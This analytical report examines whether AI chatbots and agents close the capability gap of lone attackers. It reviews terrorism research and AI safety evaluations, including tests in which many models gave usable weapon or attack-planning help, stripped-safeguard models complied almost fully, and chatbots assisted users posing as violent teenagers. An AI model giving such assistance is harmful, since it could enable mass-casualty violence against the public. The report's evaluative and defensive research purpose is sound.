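# Lone attackers, the capabilities they lack, and whether AI agents supply them

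## Lone actors, uplift and AI agents: the background

Lone-actor violence is political or mass violence that one person plans and carries out without direction from a group. Researchers have long found that more people want to do serious harm than are able to do it. Many plots fail because the plotter lacks a skill, cannot keep a long project going, or reveals the plan. This lack of ability protects the public. AI systems can now take a goal, plan the steps towards it and carry out many of them with little supervision. Do these systems remove that protection by planning and acting for would-be attackers?

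Whether AI agents can supply what a lone attacker lacks depends on which ability is missing. An AI system that writes excellent computer code is of little use to someone whose plan fails because they cannot do the hands-on work.

### Who counts as a lone actor

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, ran a project on lone attackers with Leiden University and other partners. Under its working definition, reported in *Lone-Actor Terrorism* (Ellis, Pantucci and colleagues, 2016), a lone-actor terrorist threatens or uses violence, alone or in a small cell, to influence a wider audience and for reasons beyond personal or material gain. The attacker has no direct support in planning, preparing or executing the attack, and nobody else directs the decision to act, though others may have inspired it. The researchers turned this definition into six criteria, limited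 cells to three people, and included a case only if they had positive evidence for every criterion. This requirement kept out doubtful cases but also excluded some genuine ones. The final dataset contained 120 lone actors, from plots as well as completed attacks, across thirty European countries between 2000 and 2014.

Scholars disagree about what "lone" means. Pantucci, Ellis and Chaplais reviewed more than fifty publications for the same project in *Lone-Actor Terrorism* (2015) and found no consistent definition. The Danish Security and Intelligence Service excludes anyone who has ever been in contact with a terrorist group, even years before. The terrorism scholar Jessica Stern includes small groups if they are inspired by a terrorist ideology and belong to no established organisation, while Ramón Spaaij counts only individuals. Investigators usually find that a supposedly solitary attacker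 had contacts, and they often find leakage, which is the attacker's disclosure of intent or preparation to other people beforehand. Most authors who keep the word therefore mean that nobody gave the attacker orders, not that the attacker knew nobody. Two studies of "lone actors" may be counting rather different people, so their figures do not combine well.

The looser definition of a lone actor is more useful for questions about AI. It covers people who plan and carry out violence without direction or direct help from a group, though they often have social ties to sympathisers. It also includes mass attackers with no political message, whom the RUSI and Leiden criteria leave out. However, the criterion about direct support dates from a time when only people could give it. Someone whose AI system does the planning has that kind of support, but still has no accomplice who might back out or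 talk to the police.

### Intent, capability and the gap between them

Intent is what a person wants and is resolved to do, and capability is what they can do. The capability gap is the difference between the harm someone wants to do and the harm they can do. According to Pantucci and colleagues, Spaaij thought that lone attacks might be growing more common without the attackers becoming more violent or effective. His reasons concern both intent, because few people radicalise as far as violence, and capability, because turning theory into action is hard. Fear doesn't fit neatly into either category. A person alone has to overcome it without comrades, and someone who wants to attack but is too afraid lacks something other than knowledge or desire.

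Capability can be divided into six parts. Information is knowing what would have to be done. Planning is turning that knowledge into a sequence of steps the person has the means to carry out. Persistence is continuing through weeks or months of tedium and setbacks. Physical execution is whatever a person must do with hands and materials, and much of it depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and which written instructions convey poorly. Cyber execution is the equivalent for attacks on computer systems, where the whole act may consist of commands to a machine. Staying undetected means finishing all of this before relatives, suppliers or the police notice.

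This report treats them separately because a person can have most of them and still fail. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of AI and biological threats, similarly recommends that people who test AI systems separately measure the finding of information, experimental planning, troubleshooting, physical execution and recovery from failure. It judges that lone actors gain mainly information and help with troubleshooting, while their lack of expertise and the difficulty of physical execution still hold them back. An organised group can pool skills and equipment, so the same information is more useful to the group than to an individual. The review also warns against comparing existing estimates directly, because some come from written tests and others from work in real laboratories.

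### Uplift is a comparison

Uplift is the improvement in a person's performance with an AI system over what the same person could do with the internet and other ordinary means. Suppose a driver with no training replaces a failed alternator with help from an AI system. Nobody can tell from the result alone how much the AI contributed, because the driver also had a repair manual, instructional videos and a forum for owners of the same car, and might have managed with those.

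To measure it, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend at least three test conditions: people working without AI but with the usual tools, the AI working by itself, and people working with the AI. They then divide the performance of people with AI by the performance of people without it, so that

U = (person with AI) / (person alone).

Suppose that 40 of 100 novices (people with little or no training in the task) can replace the alternator with manuals and videos, and 60 of another 100 can when they also have an AI system. U is then 60/40, or 1.5. The AI can't repair a car by itself, however well it would do in a written exam for mechanics. The paper criticizes much current safety testing for overlooking this distinction. Testers score a model's answers, or try to provoke harmful output and stop once they get it, but neither method measures what a person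 could do with the output or without it.

When nobody in the unaided group succeeds, the ratio's denominator is zero and U becomes infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a sign of a new capability that calls for the highest level of scrutiny. That seems right as a warning, but the ratio is a poor measurement here, because a small trial of a hard task will often produce no unaided successes by chance, and then a single success with AI makes it infinite. The ratio also hides the starting success rate. A rise from one success in a thousand to five gives U = 5, which Vaccaro and colleagues use as an example of an effect big enough to worry about, yet only four more people in a thousand succeed. Nobody would care about that increase if the task involved alternators, but it could be the whole problem if the task involved a weapon that kills thousands.

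Uplift also varies with the person. A chatbot that makes a large difference to a novice gives a trained mechanic little help. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, argues that evaluators should specify the attacker in advance, including their prior knowledge, technical skill, money, organisation, infrastructure and available time. Without these details, the claim that a model provides uplift means very little.

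### Advice and delegation

A chatbot is an AI system that answers in conversation and leaves every action to the user. An AI agent pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a code runner or an email account, with little human direction. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* defines an agent similarly and adds that it adapts as it works through steps with uncertain outcomes. Kenneth Yeo Yaoren, who studies political violence at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS) in Singapore, writes in RSIS's *When AI Agents Recruit* that generative AI produces content, while agentic AI works out what the user wants, makes a plan and carries it out through digital tools. If a driver needs to replace an alternator, a chatbot can explain which one fits and which bolts to loosen. An agent can find the part number, compare sellers, place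 the order, book an hour on a garage ramp and move the booking if the parcel is late, but the driver still has to do the physical work.

The core of an agent is usually a language model of the kind that runs a chatbot. A program around the model gives it the goal and a description of the available tools. The model breaks the goal into steps, picks one, and writes a command in a format that the program recognises, such as a search or a line of code. The program runs the command and returns the result to the model as text. The model compares the result with what the step was supposed to achieve, then moves on, tries again or changes the plan. A model can work with only so much text at once, so the program also keeps a record of what has happened so far, often a file of notes, which the model can reread. Some agents hand parts of the job to other agents. The process repeats until the model marks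 the goal as complete or the time or money runs out. An unnoticed early mistake spoils the later steps, so agents' measured performance on long tasks matters a great deal to the question of persistence.

There is a good argument that advice alone should change little. Bomb-making manuals have circulated freely for decades without a surge in sophisticated attacks, and Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, put this down to the difficulty of execution. Knowledge, they say, has rarely been the only thing missing. But they also think a chatbot differs from a manual in a way that matters. A manual cannot answer a follow-up question or help when something goes wrong. A human mentor can, but every conversation with a mentor is a chance of exposure. AI offers the mentor's flexibility to a person who confides in no one. (That is a little too strong for a chatbot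 on a company's servers, since the company may be monitoring the conversation.)

Someone who takes an AI's advice still needs the skill, patience and nerve to carry out each step, but someone who delegates a step to an agent doesn't need them for that step. In the design that Vaccaro and colleagues propose, the condition in which the AI works alone is a useful control when the AI only advises, but comes close to being the main result when the AI can act. How much a person can delegate depends on the agent's tools. An agent can carry out some acts on a computer entirely, but only peripheral parts of most physical acts. Kempkey and colleagues expect agents to narrow the gap between planning and execution, and they name deployment, the stage at which an attacker uses a weapon, as the area where agents are least developed.

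Safeguards are the refusals, filters, monitoring and account bans that AI providers use to limit misuse. Developers combine several layers of them because each one can fail. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), sophisticated attackers who had ten attempts still got past safeguards about half the time, although a typical lone novice is less skilled than these attackers.

An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run without the developer's monitoring. The developer of a closed model can update its filters, cut off a user or shut the system down, but Zhang stresses that none of this is possible once a model's files are out. In November 2025 the *International AI Safety Report* put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. Any protection that depends on a provider monitoring its users therefore stops working for a given capability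 once open-weight models match it.

### Why the question belongs to catastrophic risk

The March 2026 Annual Threat Assessment (U.S. Intelligence Community, 2026) calls attacks by US-based lone offenders the "most likely terrorist attack scenario in the Homeland". Its examples are the New Year's Day attack in New Orleans in 2025, which killed 15 people, and the attack on a pro-Israel gathering in Boulder, Colorado, that June. It attributes the threat partly to years of military and police pressure, which have left al-Qaeda and the Islamic State less able to train and send operatives, so they put their effort into inspiring or enabling people who already live in the West. In her Senate testimony, *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*, Director of National Intelligence Gabbard (2026) counted at least three Islamist attacks in the United States in 2025 and at least 15 US-based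 plotters whom law enforcement stopped. Roughly half of those plotters had some online contact with Islamist terrorists, so "lone" is again an imprecise description.

The terrorism pages of the assessment deal almost entirely with Islamist violence, but researchers with a wider scope rank the threats similarly. *Global Terrorism Threat Assessment 2026* (Byman and Margolis, 2026) traces the threat inside the United States mainly to lone actors and loose networks, often with niche or blended ideologies. *Global terrorism falls to a decade low but western fatalities surge* (Vision of Humanity, 2026), a summary of the 2026 Global Terrorism Index, reports that lone attackers have carried out 93 per cent of fatal attacks in the West since 2021.

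None of this makes lone attackers a catastrophic risk, because fifteen deaths, terrible as they are, fall far below the scale that "catastrophic" usually implies. The intelligence assessment's section on AI discusses military targeting, weapons design and cyber operations, but not lone attackers. The concern that AI could make lone attackers a catastrophic risk comes from an argument about skill. The methods open to almost anyone kill people in ones and tens, but methods that might kill thousands have required rare skills, and few people with those skills want to use them that way. The need for rare skill has therefore limited mass harm, and the fear is that AI removes that limit while the number of people with violent intent stays the same.

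Kempkey and colleagues put the matter into a simple product for catastrophic terrorism, by groups as well as individuals:

expected harm = attempt rate × success rate × severity.

They judge that AI help with planning has a "realistic possibility" of raising the rate of attempts and the rate of success in the near term, and is unlikely to raise severity. With more capable agents, they consider increases in the first two "likely or probable" and an increase in severity a realistic possibility. These phrases come from the graded vocabulary of British intelligence assessment, and here they describe only the direction of a change, not its size. They assume throughout that such attackers get access to capable systems. They also find little evidence that using AI for planning in 2025 plots and attacks produced a much better outcome for the attacker than older methods would have.

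Terrorist groups may be held back by their own interests as well as by a lack of ability. The same paper points out that groups with close ties to a local population have reason to avoid indiscriminate slaughter, since they would lose recruits, money and legitimacy. A lone actor has no recruits to lose, so preventing such an attack depends more on the actor's lack of capability.

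## What lone attackers have lacked

Past cases broadly support the idea that prevention depends heavily on what lone attackers cannot do, since most known plots by lone actors have killed nobody. But attackers lacked some abilities much more often than others, a few lacked very little, and researchers know almost nothing about the people who gave up.

### How often lone attacks kill

In *Understanding Lone Wolf Terrorism*, Spaaij (2012) gathered every terrorist attack by a single person that he could find in fifteen countries (the United States, Canada, Australia, Russia and eleven others in Europe) between 1968 and 2010. He started from two large collections of incidents, chiefly the Global Terrorism Database, and checked the cases against media and security reports. He included attacks, even failed ones, if they had a political, ideological or religious goal and the attacker meant to intimidate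 or send a message to people beyond the immediate victims. He found 198 attacks by 88 people, and these attacks made up 1.8 per cent of the 11,235 terrorist attacks in those countries. A lone attack killed 0.62 people on average, against about 1.6 for terrorist attacks in general.

Spaaij attributes the low death toll partly to a gap between what lone attackers intend and what they can do, and partly to things they lack almost by definition, such as a large organisation, allies and territory. This is plausible, but a death rate can't establish it, because an attacker may intend to kill only one person. Volkert van der Graaf, who assassinated the Dutch politician Pim Fortuyn in 2002, killed the one person he meant to kill, so he had no capability gap.

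The average is also fragile. Five people carried out 89 of the 198 attacks, so the figure of 0.62 depends a good deal on a handful of serial attackers. If one divides the 123 deaths by the number of attackers instead, the average is 1.4. A single case can move it a long way as well. Anders Breivik, who killed 77 people in Norway in July 2011, falls outside the data by both date and country, and one more attack with 77 deaths would have raised the average from 0.62 to about 1.0. (A reviewer at War on the Rocks, a website on security policy, also noted the cut-off date as a limitation.)

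RUSI and Leiden University's European database includes plots as well as attacks, so it gives some idea of how many failed. *Analysing the Processes of Lone-Actor Terrorism* (Ellis, Pantucci and colleagues, 2016) counts 98 plots between 2000 and 2014, of which 72 became attacks. About 76 per cent of the plots killed nobody, and 58 per cent injured nobody. Early arrests explain only part of this. If 24 per cent of the 98 plots caused deaths, then 23 or 24 of the 72 attacks did, so about two-thirds of the attacks killed nobody.

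Not all of these were failures of people acting alone. By Spaaij's count, about three-quarters of all terrorist attacks in his fifteen countries caused no casualties, and lone attackers carried out very few of those. Groups often fail too, and some attacks target property.

For the United States, however, the literature supports the intelligence community's view that lone actors are the country's deadliest terrorist threat, according to CNA (2025), an American research organisation. Schuurman and Carthy (2023) cite findings that lone actors made up 6 per cent of American terrorist perpetrators by 2015 but carried out 25 per cent of the attacks, and that lone-actor attacks have caused more deaths and injuries than other forms of terrorism. Some of the gap between 6 and 25 per cent would exist even if lone actors were no more capable, because a group attack often has several perpetrators and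 a lone attack has one.

The rest of the disagreement probably comes from different definitions of a lone attack, since Spaaij's own figure for lone attackers' share of American attacks is 5 per cent, and a few more years of data could hardly raise that to 25. Access to weapons may also matter. Earlier research found that lone attackers are significantly more lethal in the United States, possibly because guns are easier to get there. If so, the American figures fit the idea of a capability gap quite well, since an attacker needs less skill when a weapon is easily available.

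### Which abilities were missing

Deaths per attack are a crude measure of ability. In *Lone Actor Terrorist Attack Planning and Preparation*, Schuurman, Bakker and colleagues (2018) studied how attackers prepared. They began with the 119 lone-actor terrorists whom Paul Gill, John Horgan and Paige Deckert had examined in 2014, ranked them by how much information existed about their preparations, kept 43 and added 12 others. They coded these 55 cases, from Europe and North America up to 2015, for 198 variables. They had police files for five Dutch cases and relied on court documents, biographies and press reports for the rest. The table gives their main findings on capability, with the share of cases for which they found no information.

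| Feature of the case | Share of the 55 | No information |
|---|---|---|
| At least rudimentary planning | 71% | 11% |
| Military or paramilitary training | 15% | 7% |
| Firearms training | 35% | 29% |
| Steps to raise extra money | 13% | 29% |
| Measures to keep the plot secret | 26% | 18% |
| Help from others with planning | 16% | 11% |
| Help from others with preparation | 29% | 7% |

The last column matters because the shares appear to be of all 55 people, so a case without information lowers the share just as a definite "no" would. Without those cases, about half of the attackers had taken firearms training. Schuurman and colleagues suggest that limited expertise with weapons may explain why lone attacks kill fewer people than group attacks. The figures are compatible with that, but they don't suggest that nearly all the attackers were untrained.

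In this sample, as in the European one, roughly one known plot in four never became an attack. Some 74 per cent of the 55 carried out an attack, including the 13 per cent whose attack failed while under way. The authorities arrested the other 26 per cent late in their preparations.

Information is probably what lone attackers have lacked least. *What do closed source data tell us about lone-actor terrorist behaviour?*, by Gill, Corner and colleagues, draws on British police files, intelligence reports and interviews with case officers, which academics rarely get to use. It covers 49 people who committed or planned lone-actor terrorism in the United Kingdom between 1995 and 2015, including some isolated pairs and some people with links to a group's command. About 82 per cent had learned from virtual sources, and investigators found bomb-making manuals in 71 per cent of cases. Just over 16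 per cent had received any hands-on training.

Those instructions rarely led to deadly bombings. In the European database, 39 perpetrators used the internet to acquire tactical knowledge, and 21 of them downloaded manuals. Ten of the 21 went on to launch attacks with explosives, while the authorities stopped most of the others. Ellis and colleagues report that only one of those ten attacks, Breivik's bombing in Oslo, directly killed anyone. This is perhaps the clearest evidence in the literature that obtaining instructions and carrying them out are separate abilities. But the manuals of that period could not answer questions, so this evidence doesn't show what better advice would have done.

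Practical training seems to have made a difference, though the evidence is thin. European perpetrators with military training killed an average of 2.29 people each, compared with 1.47 for those without it. The best counterexample is Breivik, the deadliest person in Ellis and colleagues' database, who had no military training. Excluding him lowers the second average to 0.68. The authorities prevented 18 per cent of the attacks planned by people with military training or experience, and 36 per cent of those planned by others. Ellis and colleagues think that training may have helped people avoid detection, but they do not claim to have shown this.

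Lone attackers are no less trained than the people around them. *The Base Rate Study*, which compares lone-actor terrorists with survey samples from the general population, finds that the terrorists were significantly more likely to have military experience. They were also more likely to have low self-control, a history of substance abuse, a diagnosed mental disorder or no job. These problems would make a long and tedious project harder for many people, though not necessarily for everyone.

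There is almost no direct evidence on persistence. Schuurman and colleagues found that most parts of preparation began months or even years before the attack or arrest, so the people in their sample persisted for a long time, at least intermittently. But the sample included only people who carried out an attack or came close to one, which leaves out those who gave up earlier. The evidence on planning is also limited. About 71 per cent did at least a little planning, and 60 per cent weighed constraints such as how well protected a target was, so the ability to make a simple plan was common. Nobody has scored the quality of the plans, though a simple attack may require only a rudimentary one.

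The British police-file study also separates four elements that come before an attack: having a grievance, growing more intent on acting, acquiring the capability, and planning the attack. The vast majority of the 49 showed signs of each. The study counts psychological readiness as part of capability, alongside technical skill, which fits the point that fear is a separate barrier. It cannot show how often people with a grievance and real intent fail to acquire the capability or plan an attack, because the police would seldom have identified such people as terrorists.

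### Secrecy and leakage

Judged by their own goals, lone attackers have done worst at secrecy. Only about a quarter of the 55 took measures to keep the plot secret, and 6 per cent protected their data. Schuurman and colleagues call this their most surprising finding. They reject the explanation that many attackers expected to die and so didn't care about evidence, because a person who wants to die in an attack still has to avoid arrest before it.

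Leakage was even more common than carelessness. Some 86 per cent told other people about their extremist convictions, 58 per cent gave others the impression that they were involved in something suspicious and potentially violent, and 26 per cent revealed a specific intention, such as a plan to kill a particular person. People who expressed a specific wish to do harm did so mostly offline. On average, leakage began years before the attack and before most of the practical preparation, which in principle gives families and the police a good deal of time to act. In 27 per cent of cases, the authorities already suspected the person of involvement in terrorism during the planning.

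It is uncertain how much of this holds for lone attackers in general. In the European database, only 46 per cent of perpetrators showed leakage of any kind. Of those, 35 per cent revealed only extreme views, 44 per cent gave some sign that they meant to act, and 21 per cent shared details of the attack. The definitions are too similar to explain the whole gap between 86 and 46 per cent. The way Schuurman and colleagues chose their cases is a more likely cause. They selected cases with detailed files, and an attacker who talked a great deal leaves many witnesses and therefore a more detailed file. The European researchers had the opposite problem, because they worked from public sources that lacked many details.

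The British police files avoid some of both problems. In them, 73.5 per cent of the offenders had expressed a desire to hurt others, in speech or writing, and 63 per cent had an identifiable bystander, typically someone who saw worrying behaviour without knowing the plan or sharing the cause. So most lone plotters in Britain probably gave some warning sign. It is less clear whether anyone could have acted on these signs, since far more people make threats than carry them out.

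Poor secrecy, unlike lack of skill, has protected the public even from plotters who were able to carry out an attack. This protection depends on whom the plotter talks to, which the use of AI systems may change.

### What a group supplies

Training is the most obvious thing a group can give its members. A trainer can demonstrate a task, watch the learner attempt it and point out mistakes, whereas a manual can only describe the task. This matters most for tacit knowledge. None of the lone-actor studies reports how often attackers failed because nobody corrected their mistakes, but in Britain 82 per cent learned from virtual sources and 16 per cent had hands-on training, which suggests that few had the chance to be corrected.

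Groups can also divide the work. One member can raise money while another acquires a skill, so nobody needs to be good at everything. *The Emergence of Lone Wolf Terrorism* (Smith, Gruenewald and colleagues, 2015) compared lone attackers with groups in American federal terrorism cases. Schuurman and colleagues report that, in this study, groups and cells carried out three times as many preparatory acts as lone actors, and lone actors completed a smaller proportion of their attacks. More preparation presumably allows more ambitious operations, but it also gives the authorities more to notice.

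Lack of money is a weaker explanation. Only 13 per cent of the 55 tried to raise more than they already had, which Schuurman and colleagues take as a sign that simple attacks are cheap. Lack of funds might well have ruled out costlier plans early on, but the data do not record plans that people dropped for that reason.

Encouragement may be the most underrated thing a group provides. Spaaij draws on the sociologist Randall Collins, who argues that violence is difficult because it conflicts with ordinary social interaction, and that even committed people have to overcome tension and fear. Members of a small group give one another the emotional solidarity to do so, which a lone attacker can at best imagine. Schuurman and colleagues add that people who don't believe an attack is feasible find it hard to stay motivated. Intent therefore depends partly on capability, and anything that made an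 attack look more feasible could raise the number of attempts even if it made them no more likely to succeed.

Many people whom researchers classify as lone actors had some of these benefits anyway. In the 2018 study, 62 per cent had contact with radicals, extremists or terrorists, 31 per cent had at some point belonged to or taken part in such a group, and 78 per cent had received outside encouragement or justification for violence. *End of the Lone Wolf* (Schuurman, Lindekilde and colleagues, 2019) draws on the same research project and concludes that social ties are critical to both the motive and the capability of lone actors, and that the "lone wolf" category should perhaps be abandoned. *Scattered Attacks*, a later theoretical article, also calls it a recurrent finding that most lone actors are "not that alone".

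The evidence is better for motive than for means. The 78 per cent includes people who only read or watched extremist material, which is hardly a social tie in the usual sense. Just under a third had concrete help with preparation, ranging from advice on weapons to a place to hide afterwards. The studies also don't compare attackers with radicals who had the same contacts but never attacked anyone. The RUSI and Leiden database can't settle the matter, because its definition of a lone actor excludes anyone who had direct support.

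Still, one-third is a sizable minority, and such help could be decisive. Terry Nichols helped Timothy McVeigh prepare the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, which killed 168 people. Spaaij leaves the bombing out of his count for that reason and argues that Nichols helped McVeigh turn theory into action. Mohammed Merah, who attacked French soldiers and a Jewish school in 2012, had help with logistics and transport.

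Others went without help because they could not find any. Brunon Kwiecień, whom Polish police arrested in 2012 on suspicion of planning to attack parliament, apparently acted alone only after he had failed to recruit a cell. David Copeland, who bombed London in 1999, may have tried to form one too. According to Schuurman and colleagues, people like these are often alone because of poor social skills, their disposition or borderline mental health problems, and seldom by tactical choice. They are an important group for the question of AI assistance because they wanted accomplices but other people were unwilling to join them.

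### Where the gap gives little protection

The thesis that a lack of ability holds lone attackers back has to account for those who killed many people. Besides Breivik, they include Omar Mateen, who killed 49 people in Florida in 2016, and Nidal Hasan, who killed 13 at the Fort Hood army base in 2009. Such attacks are rare but cause a large share of all the deaths. Breivik killed 77 of the 94 people killed by right-wing attackers in the European database.

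Most of the deadliest cases involved firearms, which other people had designed, manufactured and tested. In the European data, every plot that relied on firearms alone became an attack, compared with 45 per cent of the plots that relied on explosives. Firearms caused 89 per cent of the roughly 195 deaths, and explosives caused 4 per cent, or about eight deaths. Breivik's bomb killed eight people, so the other lone bombers in the fifteen years of data seem to have killed almost nobody.

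Lone attackers often had all or nearly all the capabilities they needed for simple attacks, so help from an AI system would add little. The public's safety depended on other things, such as weapons restrictions, alert relatives and the fact that few people want to carry out such attacks. Attackers lacked far more of what they needed for methods that require making something or getting many steps right.

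Skill did not guarantee high casualties either. Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", was patient, secretive and technically able, but he killed three people and injured 23 over seventeen years. Franz Fuchs, an Austrian with detailed knowledge of electronics and chemistry, killed four people over nearly three years. Both mostly targeted particular individuals, so their low totals may reflect their aims. Even so, their cases are a reason not to assume that a lone attacker with expert skills will kill hundreds.

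Schuurman and colleagues write that lone actors generally prefer unsophisticated methods, or have to adopt them because of their limited resources and know-how. Added capability from AI will change little if most lone attackers prefer simple methods, but it could change a great deal if they use them only because they can't manage anything else. The evidence is mixed. Some 44 per cent of the 55 tried to construct explosive devices, which suggests that many people attempt things beyond their reach. But preparation often began before the attacker had settled on a target, and Schuurman and colleagues think that some people may fit their intentions to their abilities instead of the reverse.

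### Chemical, biological and other unconventional weapons

The record on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons leaves the same uncertainty. In *An Army of One*, Ackerman and Pinson (2014) used two databases of CBRN incidents to compare lone actors and small independent cells with formal terrorist organisations. The lone actors' plots and attacks were cruder, smaller and less frequent, but Ackerman and Pinson still regard lone actors as a genuine threat, at least as a potential source of mass disruption.

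*CBRN terrorism by non-state actors* reports a talk that Pinson gave at START, a University of Maryland research consortium. Her team examined 458 events between 1990 and 2011, and she concluded that lone actors and independent cells "hardly demonstrate the behavior of the super-empowered individual of our nightmares". They made up 14 per cent of the perpetrators, and none of them used nuclear material. However, 51 per cent of their events ended in an actual attack, compared with 42 per cent for formal organisations.

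Lone attackers carried out a larger proportion of their plots than organisations did, although they were less capable. A likely reason is that, as Ackerman and Pinson observe, lone actors largely match their ambitions to their capabilities. A person who attempts something crude is more likely to get as far as an attack than an organisation that attempts something difficult. The completion rate is therefore a poor measure of how dangerous the attempts were.

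Calibration also makes past attacks a doubtful guide to future ones. If people attempted little because they could do little, the modest record reflects their abilities, and we can't infer from it what they would try with better help. Pinson points out that lone actors often have narrow causes and individual aims, and people with such aims might have no use for a weapon that kills thousands. The published data do not distinguish between these explanations for the modest record.

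Large organisations have not done much better. An article from NDU Press (2018), the publisher of the US National Defense University, cites more than 517 cases since 1990 in which non-state actors pursued or tried to use weapons of mass destruction (WMD), including 107 involving biological agents and 400 involving chemical agents. It still refers to an "absence of WMD attacks", and sets aside some cases because the perpetrators' intentions or the number of casualties are in doubt. Most groups with members, money and time fell short, which suggests that a lone attacker who gained everything a typical terrorist group has would still lack a good deal.

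### Plots that nobody recorded

All these figures cover only known plots. Ellis and colleagues warn that their database lacks plots that plotters abandoned or authorities disrupted early, because many of these never become public. Spaaij writes of a "hidden figure" for the same reason. CIDOB's *Lone-Actor terrorism in Europe*, a think-tank study of 56 attacks by 46 people between 2001 and 2021, describes its list as only a selection of cases that the press covered.

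The omissions bias the record in opposite directions. Spaaij had to leave out many attacks whose perpetrators remain unknown, because it is very hard to classify such an attack as the work of one person. The people who were best at secrecy are therefore the most likely to be missing, which makes lone attackers look more careless than they are. Leaving out abandoned plots makes them look more capable than they are, because it removes the people who managed least.

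The samples are also small. In the 2018 study, the 15 per cent with military or paramilitary training are eight people out of 55. Even if the sample were random, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 8 to 26 per cent. The sample was not random, one researcher did the coding, and most of the cases predate 2011. The studies are also less independent of one another than they seem. The leakage figures of 86 and 58 per cent in *End of the Lone Wolf* are repeated from the 2018 article, although the wider project eventually covered 125 cases. *The Data Collection Challenge* (Gill 2020) compares similar studies and shows that choices about definitions and sources change how common a given behaviour appears to be.

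The plots missing from the European database matter most. If nine others ended before anyone heard of them for each of the 98 it records, the share that became attacks would be 72 out of 980, or 7 per cent, instead of 73 per cent. Nobody knows how many unrecorded plots there were or why the people behind them stopped. Better instructions might have helped those who got stuck on a practical problem, but would not have helped those who lost interest or were too frightened.

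## Information and advice: what tests of AI models show

Of the capabilities a lone attacker needs, information is probably the one most rarely lacking. It is also the one an AI model can most easily supply, since these models write answers. Researchers study this help with two kinds of test. In a compliance test, they ask a model for help with something harmful, record whether it answers, and sometimes grade the answer. In an uplift trial, they give the same tasks to people with and without access to the model and compare the results.

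The main tests that deal directly with terrorism are compliance tests. They show what a would-be attacker could get an AI model to write, but not how much that text would help the attacker.

### One question, one answer

The Counter-Terrorism AI (CT-AI) Benchmark is a collection of requests that a terrorist might make of an AI model. Tech Against Terrorism, a London non-profit that works to disrupt terrorist activity online, published the first results in July in a press release, *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026). *Guardrails Under Test*, by the organisation's director, Hadley (2026), explains the method. The pilot graded nearly 2,500 responses from 23 open-weight and four closed models, or about 90 per model. The researchers had listed 152 ways terrorists could misuse AI, and the pilot covered 26 of them. (The press release gives 151, and counts 2,500 prompts instead of responses, but neither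 difference affects the results.) According to Tech Against Terrorism, the prompts came from real terrorist use cases. The testers asked each question once, in English, and did not follow up or try again after a refusal.

Hadley classed about a third of the responses as usable, meaning that they gave real assistance towards making a weapon or planning a mass-casualty attack, beyond what an ordinary web search would return. For comparison, the organisation had an AI agent run equivalent searches, collected what a competent person could find in a similar amount of time, and graded the difference between that material and the models' responses. On chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive subjects, 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer that went beyond what was publicly available online. Nine gave technically accurate content that someone could act on.

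Hadley calls this difference "uplift", but it is a difference between two texts. The pilot had no participants, so it could not measure whether the answers improved anyone's performance. A reader may not be able to use what an answer adds to the search results. Still, the comparison with web search is a strength, because it stops the test from counting every answer on a forbidden subject as dangerous.

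The models fully refused 57 per cent of the requests. In another 15 per cent of responses, they began by refusing but then supplied the content. If the full refusals contained nothing usable, roughly three-quarters of the responses that were not full refusals were usable. Compliance varied widely between models and between framings of the same request.

Two of the 27 models were versions whose safeguards other people had removed, and they complied with 89 and 100 per cent of requests. If every model received the same number of questions, leaving these two out would lower the usable share only slightly, from a third to no less than about 28 per cent. A bigger problem is that the average counts a little-known open-weight model as much as a chatbot that millions of people use, so it doesn't measure a typical person's chance of getting usable help if they asked.

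Hadley describes every figure in the pilot as a lower bound, because real users can rephrase a question or ask again. That is reasonable for what the models would eventually write. But the figures aren't necessarily a lower bound on how much the models would help an attacker, who may be unable to use an answer that a grader marks as usable.

Refusal rates also varied by subject. Models refused about 80 per cent of requests about explosives and far fewer on several other subjects, some of which, such as edged weapons, require very little knowledge. Explosives are where past lone attackers most clearly had instructions and still failed, so the models were most cautious on a subject where better advice might make a difference. However, the pilot ended each exchange after one refusal, whereas a determined user would keep trying.

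The organisation extended the test to more than 130 models in October. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* (2026) reports that three in five models failed, even though some prompts opened by plainly stating that the user was a terrorist who intended mass harm. A model fails if it scores below 90 out of 100 or gives even one complete and specific answer on a mass-casualty subject. That is a sensible standard for a developer, because one such answer may be all an attacker needs. However, a model could refuse nearly all of several hundred requests and still fail. The October figure counts models and the July figure counts responses, so comparing them does not show that models became more compliant.

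A pass also applies only to the version the researchers tested. One small open-weight model scored 97 out of 100 as released and about 3 with its safeguards removed, according to *Güvenlik önlemleri kaldırılan 5 yapay zeka modelinden 3'ü terörle ilgili testleri geçemedi* (2026), a report on the update by the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı.

### Chatbots that most people use

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a group that campaigns against online harm, worked with CNN on "Killer Apps", a study of consumer chatbots. The researchers tested ten chatbots on 18 scenarios in November and December 2025 and analysed 720 responses, according to Insurance Business' *Most AI chatbots aid in planning violent attacks*. The scenarios reflected real attacks in the United States and the European Union, and the researchers posed as users who signalled an interest in violence, according to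 Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful*. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* adds that they posed as 13-year-old boys; children hinting at violence should have been among the easiest cases for safeguards to catch.

Eight of the ten chatbots gave assistance in more than half of the scenarios. Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence* describes the findings as limited in scope and statistical rigour. That criticism is fair for the ranking of individual chatbots, because with about 72 responses each, a chatbot's measured rate could easily be ten percentage points too high or too low. It is weaker for the overall finding, because chance alone is very unlikely to make eight out of ten chatbots look permissive.

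A more serious limitation is the kind of help the chatbots gave. According to Better Internet for Kids (2026), a European Union initiative on children's safety online, it included where to buy weapons and the layouts of schools and political offices. Much of this is ordinary local information that a search engine would also return. "Killer Apps" is therefore good evidence that most chatbots kept answering a user who had given them reason to stop, but it does little to show that the user gained an ability.

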